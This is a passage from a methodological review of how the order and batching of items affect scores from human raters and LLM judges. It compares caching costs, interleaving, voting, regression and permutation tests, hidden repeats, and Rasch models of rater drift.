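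Prompt caching removes most of the cost of sending the rubric again with each single-item prompt, which is the usual objection to such prompts. The provider stores the processed version of a text that many prompts begin with, and charges less for reusing it. Let S be the number of shared tokens, L the length of an item in tokens, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The table shows the input cost per item in token-equivalents, with S = 1,000, L = 100, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

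| Set-up | Formula | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 1,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached | cS + L | 200 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 140 |
| Batch, cached | cS/k + L | 104 |

Isolation with a cache costs 60 token-equivalents more per item than batching without a cache, and 96 more than batching with one. For 10,000 items, the extra 60 per item adds up to 600,000 token-equivalents, or 60 cents at $1 per million input tokens. Isolation with a cache is cheaper than uncached batching when c is below 1/k, which here means batches of fewer than ten items.

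These sums exclude the one-off charge for storing the text and the cost of the judge's output, and they assume that all the shared text comes before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request after the items, so they would have to be rearranged to use a cache. Commercial providers cache the opening text of a prompt only if it is at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model. A 500-token rubric would therefore be too short to cache, and isolation would cost 600 token-equivalents per item, against 120 for a batch of 25. On a project's own servers there is no minimum, and reusing the text costs almost nothing.

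A judge that sees one item at a time has nothing to compare it with, so its scale can still be arbitrary. A project can put fixed examples of each score into the shared text. Ten examples of 100 tokens each would add 100 token-equivalents per item at the cached price. Past cases strongly influenced the judges that Yao and colleagues tested, so the choice of examples would affect the scores, but the judge would score every item against the same examples.

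### Interleaving and voting

If items must share a conversation, Temkit recommends alternating between those that probably deserve a yes and those that probably deserve a no. This advice is based on a test in which three models judged 21 items in one conversation. In the sorted version, seven clear "yes" items came first, then seven ambiguous ones, then seven clear "no" items. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% by about the point where the clear "no" items began, which Temkit describes as drift. The interleaved version showed no trend. A perfect judge would also have produced much the same rise in the sorted version and no trend in the interleaved one.

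Temkit also compared these verdicts with those from fresh conversations. The verdicts shifted by 0.46 standard deviations in the interleaved order. In the sorted order they shifted by 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Temkit interprets the larger shift as a move towards "no", but the direction is as doubtful here as in the main experiment. Sorting isn't necessarily better, because opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the sorted order, but the test gives little support for interleaving.

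Under the contrast model above, strictly alternating good and bad items widens the gap between them by a factor of 1 + c, compared with 1 + c/4 in the Williams square, because each item follows one of the opposite kind. Alternation also requires guessing the judge's verdicts in advance. A random order requires no such guess and rarely produces long runs of good or bad items.

Temkit's other suggestion is to isolate only the items on which the judge is uncertain. But the project has to submit an item alone to find out how certain the judge is about it alone, and that already produces the isolated verdict. Confidence within a batch is a poor substitute, since Qwen3-4B was certain of its changed verdict on the student's answer about the range of tolerance.

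The other common remedy is voting, in which the judge grades the same batch several times in different random orders and the majority verdict counts. Xie and Alanwar tested five small models on the harm and short-answer tasks and measured how many of the verdict flips between two random batches remained after voting.

| Orders in the vote | Flips that remained | Cost compared with one order |
|---|---|---|
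| 3 | 71–76% | 3 times |
| 5 | 60–69% | 5 times |
| 9 | 52–60% | 9 times |

Progress is slow partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. Xie and Alanwar estimate that even with an unlimited number of orders, 4.5–8.9% of all items would still get different verdicts in two batches. Voting also does little to make verdicts on borderline items more consistent. If an item passes in 80% of independent contexts, two single verdicts disagree 32% of the time, while two majority votes of nine verdicts each disagree only 4% of the time. If it passes in 55% of them, voting reduces the disagreement only from 50% to 47%.

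Averaging the judge's probabilities keeps more information than counting votes, but it still left 49–60% of the flips that the same method produced with single orders. In the example above, running an uncached batch in nine orders also uses 9 × 140, or 1,260, token-equivalents per item. That is more than sending each item alone without a cache, and over six times as many as sending it alone with a cache.

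Voting over different random batches also averages out the effect of which items share a batch. The vote converges on the verdict an item usually gets when judged alongside others, which may differ from the verdict it gets alone. A single batch disagreed with the isolated verdict on 16.0% of items on average, and a majority vote over fifteen batches still disagreed on 12.6%, so voting can't recover the verdict the judge would have given each item alone.

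### The designs compared

| Design | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each rater | Lasting advantages for particular items or models | Scatter in single scores, and shifts that affect all items | Almost none |
| Williams square | Uneven slots and immediate neighbours | Membership, and effects of items further back | Whole squares, so few items or many orders |
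| Fixed example for each score | Uncertainty about the scale (little tested) | Contrast with the last item, streak avoidance, fatigue | Writing and reading the examples |
| Best and worst examples first | Early avoidance of extreme scores | Effects of how many good and bad items a session contains | A few minutes per rater |
| Scoring only after seeing everything | Early avoidance of extreme scores | Reliance on memory | Practical only for short series |
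| Chosen practice items | Errors early in the queue | Later drift and fatigue | Three extra items per rater in the tests |
| Session caps and breaks | Fatigue (assumed) | Order effects within a session | A longer project and more warm-ups |
| One item per prompt | All effects of other items on an LLM judge | The judge's own errors and an arbitrary scale | 60 token-equivalents per item more than uncached batches of 25 |
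| Interleaving likely passes and fails | Long one-sided runs | Contrast between neighbours | A guess at each verdict in advance |
| Voting over nine orders of a batch | 40–48% of flips between batches | Membership, and most disagreement on borderline items | Nine times the grading |
| Voting over fifteen batches | Much of the scatter from order, slot and membership | The difference between batched and isolated verdicts | Fifteen times the grading |

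## Measuring and correcting order effects in collected scores

Researchers can look for order effects in scores they have already collected if they recorded who scored each item and in what order. This works best when several raters scored the same items in different random orders, because researchers can then compare the scores an item received at different positions.

### A regression with item and rater effects

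A basic regression is

score = item effect + rater effect + g × slot + b × previous score + error.

The item effect is how well an item scores on average, and the rater effect is how lenient the rater is. If g isn't zero, scores rise or fall over the session. As in the sports studies, a negative b suggests contrast or streak avoidance, and a positive b suggests assimilation. Adding the average score that other raters gave the previous item to the regression helps separate a reaction to that item from a reaction to its score. The regression can't estimate these effects if all raters saw the same order, as they did in Beck and colleagues' tweet study.

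Leaving out the rater effects can make raters seem to assimilate. Suppose one rater passes 80% of answers and another passes 40%, and neither reacts to earlier answers. When their verdicts are pooled, 67% of answers that follow a pass also pass, compared with 50% of those that follow a fail, because the preceding pass is more likely to have come from the lenient rater.

Estimating a separate effect for each rater creates a smaller error in the opposite direction. The regression measures each score against the rater's own average, so a high score makes the rater's other scores look slightly low. With n scores per rater and no serial effect, b is about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for 10 scores and −0.005 for 200. Treating each rater's leniency as a random draw from a common distribution, as Li and Ding do for their batches of research proposals, largely avoids the problem.

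### The fixed-pool artefact

Raw comparisons of verdicts have the same problem as scores in the diving finals, where no pair could follow itself. Suppose a judge has no memory and a fixed verdict on each of n items, k of which get a "yes". The items come in random order. After a "yes", k − 1 of the other n − 1 items would get a "yes", and after a "no", k of them would. The difference is

(k − 1)/(n − 1) − k/(n − 1) = −1/(n − 1),

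whatever the value of k. With 30 items, the judge says "yes" 3.4 percentage points less often after a "yes", without reacting to anything. With six items the gap is 20 points, and with 200 it is 0.5.

Li and Ding found a raw gap of −6.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which should be compared with this baseline of −3.4 points rather than with zero. They resampled whole batches from their data 2,000 times and the gap was negative every time, but that only shows the gap is below zero. The upper end of the 95% interval is −3.9, so the interval just excludes the baseline.

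For a judge whose verdicts vary at random, the artefact is smaller. If item i gets a "yes" with probability p_i, and these probabilities have mean p̄ and variance Var(p), the expected gap is

−Var(p) / [(n − 1) p̄(1 − p̄)].

This equals −1/(n − 1) when every p_i is 0 or 1, and zero when all items are equally likely to pass. Differences in leniency between batches increase the gap, as they did for the two raters above. A raw gap can therefore be too large or too small, and subtracting 3.4 points is only a rough correction.

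Comparing verdicts that are further apart deals with both problems. In a random order, the artefact and the effect of a batch's leniency are the same for verdicts one place apart as for verdicts ten places apart. One item's influence on a later one should be much weaker at ten places. Subtracting the gap measured at ten places from the gap measured at one place therefore removes most of the distortion.

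A model with item effects accounts for the pool directly, because it compares each proposal's verdicts with that proposal's usual acceptance rate. It needs many verdicts on each proposal, including both acceptances and rejections. If a judge accepts a proposal every time, the data show only that its log-odds of acceptance are high, and the best-fitting estimate is infinite. Li and Ding handle this with a weak prior, which treats extreme values as unlikely.

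### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids most of the modelling. The analyst keeps each rater's scores attached to their items, draws new orders by the same random rule the project used, and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 shuffles, the analyst checks how often a shuffled gap is at least as extreme as the real one. The shuffled sequences contain the same verdicts, so their gaps already include the fixed-pool artefact and the analyst doesn't have to subtract it.

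The shuffling has to preserve differences that have nothing to do with order. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested whether nine LLM judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, and shuffled each judge's errors only among items of similar difficulty. This preserved each judge's error rate and the effect of item difficulty, but removed any other link between the judges' errors. A test for order effects should likewise shuffle scores only within each rater's session.

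A link between neighbouring scores may come from drift. If a rater slowly becomes stricter, neighbouring scores will be alike even if no answer affects the next. Shuffling scores only within short stretches, such as ten answers at a time, keeps most of the drift in the shuffled data. If the link is stronger in the original order than in the shuffled data, the difference is better evidence of a serial effect.

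The test also assumes that the original order was random. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its first study, which queried judges on a fixed schedule and so couldn't exclude drift or carryover. A repeat of the study balanced the order of the calls, but its results apply only to the items tested and to each judge's exact set-up, including the prompt template and the software that runs the model.

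Measuring small serial effects takes a lot of data. A 6-point gap requires 1,100 verdicts on each side, or 2,200 in total, which is 200 answers from each of 11 raters. A 3-point gap requires about four times as many.

### Hidden repeats

Neither method shows whether a rater has become stricter or the later answers are worse, unless the order was random or other raters saw the same answers at different times. Hidden repeats check this more directly. Project staff show a rater some earlier answers again, without saying so, and compare the two scores for each.

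*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of annoying phrases in research papers, included such an audit. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in each annotator's order reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%), and the other to 67 (84%). The annotators agreed with each other on 74% of all items, but much less on which phrases were annoying.

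Changed labels show inconsistency, but they show drift only if the changes go mostly in one direction. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed labels and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven, gave p-values of 1 and 0.5, so there was no sign of drift.

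But the audit could hardly have detected an order effect. If m labels change, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × 0.5^m, so even if all the changes go in the same direction, it takes six to bring the p-value below 0.05, and the second annotator changed only two labels. Repeats from the same batch also can't detect a shift between batches, and this annotator's "annoying" rate rose between batches.

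The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed by the phrases, but the share they marked "annoying" didn't rise steadily. It was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% in successive fifths of the main task. In a later session, the annotator marked 18% of a different set of phrases from 2026 papers "annoying", compared with 12% of the phrases from 2026 papers in the main task. Annoyance may have built up over a longer period than the repeats covered, but the later session also included phrases from papers written by AI models, which could have changed the annotator's standard.

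Numerical scores make repeats more informative because they also show small shifts. If the difference between a rater's two scores for the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 80 repeats give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.25 points. The project should choose the repeats at random. If it repeats only answers that got a 1, their scores can only stay the same or rise, which would look like growing leniency. Raters may also recognise a distinctive answer and remember their score, which would make their scoring look more consistent than it is.

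### Averaging over shuffled orders

Many projects try to remove order effects without measuring them, by having the judge score the items in many random orders and averaging the results. Li and Ding prove that this eventually finds the best item if the top two are far enough apart. For a judge that reacts only to its last verdict, with strength β on the log-odds scale, and a batch of V items, a sufficient gap in acceptance probability is

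|β| / (V × [1 − tanh(|β|/4)]²).

With the estimate for Gemini, β = −0.53, this is 2.3 percentage points for 30 items and 11.7 for six.

The proof needs a margin because no item follows itself in designs such as a Williams square. This usually helps the best item under contrast and hurts it under assimilation. The margin covers both cases, so averaging can also work when the gap is smaller than the margin.

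If the best item's lead is fixed and meets the condition, the success rate of averaging approaches 100% as the number of batches grows. This is consistent with the simulations in the previous section, where averaging found the best of six items only 47–48% of the time with a judge modelled on Claude, because Li and Ding made the best item's lead smaller as they added batches, to keep the task equally hard.

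A correction for order effects succeeds if it finds the item that the judge prefers. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that averaging over orders doesn't correct those preferences. Close agreement between orders therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. An audit can also miss the same effects as the design it checks. For example, if every order is a rotation of one list, nearly every item keeps the same predecessor, so comparing the orders reveals little about the effect of predecessors.

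### Comparing groups with different spreads

As the previous section explained, the curve that turns log-odds into acceptance rates can make two groups with the same mean log-odds look different, even without any context effect. Li and Ding derive what the difference in average acceptance between groups A and B approaches as the number of batches grows:

π′(μ)δ + ½π″(μ)(s_A² − s_B²) + further terms.

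Here π(θ) is the probability that the judge accepts an item of quality θ, averaged over contexts. The midpoint between the two groups' mean qualities is μ, the difference between those means is δ, and s_A² and s_B² are the variances within the groups. The first term is the real difference in mean quality, converted into a difference in acceptance probability. The slope π′ is at most ¼, so a difference of 0.4 in log-odds adds at most about 10 percentage points. The second term comes from the curvature of π and disappears if the groups have equal variances. The remaining terms are small if quality doesn't vary too widely.

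The curve relating log-odds to acceptance bends upwards where acceptance is below about 50% and downwards where it is above. A varied group therefore has a higher average acceptance than a uniform group with the same mean log-odds when the judge rejects most items, and a lower one when it accepts most. For example, two items with log-odds of +2 and −3 average 46% acceptance, compared with 38% for two items at −0.5. With the signs reversed, the varied pair averages 54% and the uniform pair 62%.

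The table shows how often a test at the 5% level found a difference between groups in simulations where the groups had the same mean log-odds but different spreads. One simulated judge's scoring depended on its last verdict, while that of the other, modelled on Claude, depended on its last three verdicts.

| Method | Judge reacts to | 30 batches | 150 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average verdicts | Last verdict | 18.1% | 54.9% |
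| Average verdicts | Last three verdicts | 26.0% | 70.5% |
| Model with item effects | Last verdict | 18.2% | 6–8% |
| Model with one earlier verdict | Last three verdicts | 24.5% | 5.5% |

All these tests resampled whole batches to estimate uncertainty. With 30 batches, the models produced about as many false positives as averaging did. The model's standard formula for uncertainty did better in the simpler case, with a false positive rate between 3.8% and 5.5% at every number of batches. When the groups were equally varied and one was better by 0.4 in log-odds, averaging picked the right group at least 99.8% of the time.

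Williams squares don't help here. In the simulations with 150 batches, averaging favoured the more varied group 98.5% of the time with the squares and 98.1% with random orders.

Li and Ding call the gap a bias because they define a group's quality as its mean log-odds, but that definition doesn't suit every project. A safety team that wants to know what share of a model's replies a judge would pass needs the average acceptance rate, not the mean log-odds. The mean log-odds is more useful for comparing the typical quality of items on a scale without a floor or ceiling, but it gives a lot of weight to differences that are hard to observe. Raising an item's acceptance from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, as much as raising another item's from 50% to 91%.

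The choice of target changed the result of a real comparison between two statistical methods, each of which had picked out pairs of related terms from a collection of statistics papers. The three judges said whether each pair was a meaningful association, in 160 shuffled batches of the 30 pairs that only one of the methods had found. A positive number means the newer method did better, as it had in an earlier human evaluation.

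| Judge | Difference in acceptance | Difference in mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | +2.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points (could be chance) | +1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | −0.18 (could be chance) |

Li and Ding count Gemini's acceptance result as wrong because it contradicts the human evaluation, but that evaluation comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the newer method, and Li was its first author. Gemini gave the same verdict in every batch for 60% of the pairs, so the estimated log-odds for those pairs depend heavily on the prior. This makes the mean log-odds a shaky standard for this judge. The table shows that the two measures can disagree, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is right.

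### Correcting for neighbours and drift

The simplest correction subtracts the estimated effect. Suppose b, the change in the current score for each point of the previous score, is −0.1. If the previous score was 2 points above average, the current score is probably 0.2 too low, so the analyst adds 0.2. This corrects the average shift, but scores for borderline answers may shift more than scores for obvious ones. The correction also adds noise if the estimate of b is poor.

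Testing researchers have developed fuller models of raters who change. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, extends a standard model that estimates the quality of each performance and the severity of each rater together. For performance j, rater r and period t, such as an hour or a day,

log-odds of score m over score m − 1 = 1.7 × (θ_j − β_rt − d_rm).

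Here θ_j is the quality of the performance, β_rt is the rater's severity in that period, and d_rm is the rater's reluctance to move from score m − 1 to m. If severity rises by 0.3, a 50% chance of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores falls to 38%.

Some earlier models estimated one shared change in severity for all raters, which hides individual drift. Others estimated each rater's severity separately in every period, which makes the estimates noisy when a period has few scores. Uto assumes instead that a rater's severity in one period is close to that in the last:

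β_rt ~ Normal(β_r,t−1, σ_r).

The standard deviation σ_r measures how much rater r drifts. The default prior has a median σ_r of about 0.14 per period. After 20 periods, a rater with that value would typically be about 0.6 from their starting severity. If they had become stricter, a 50% chance of the higher score would fall to 27%. Uto reports that linking the periods made the estimates of severity more accurate. The assumption suits gradual drift better than sudden change, because the model would partly smooth away a sudden change, such as one caused by new guidelines.

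Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, estimate the effect of neighbours and the effect of time on accuracy. In their model, a rater's severity towards the current item includes a term whose average is ρ_r × θ_prev, where θ_prev is the quality of the previous item. A positive ρ_r means that the rater is stricter after a good item, which is contrast, and a negative ρ_r means assimilation. The model uses the previous item's quality but not its score, so streak avoidance could also affect the estimate of ρ_r.

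Their model also lets discrimination, or how strongly scores depend on quality, change smoothly over the session. Suppose a rater gives the higher of two scores to 82% of items that lie one unit above the boundary between them, and to 18% of items one unit below it. If discrimination halves, these figures become 68% and 32%. If the two kinds of item are equally common, the average score stays the same, but the scores are less informative about quality. We would expect this pattern if a tired rater became careless without becoming stricter. However, the model estimates one curve for all raters, so it can't show which of them got tired.

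Uto's model has no term for the previous item, and Mignemi and colleagues' model doesn't let a rater's general severity drift over time. Evaluators who suspect both problems would need to combine the models. If all raters score the same answers at about the same time, even a combined model couldn't distinguish a shared increase in strictness from a decline in the quality of the answers. Uto's model assumes that performances come from the same distribution throughout, so it would treat a decline in quality as growing severity. Hidden repeats spread over the whole project can separate the two, because the repeated answers don't change.
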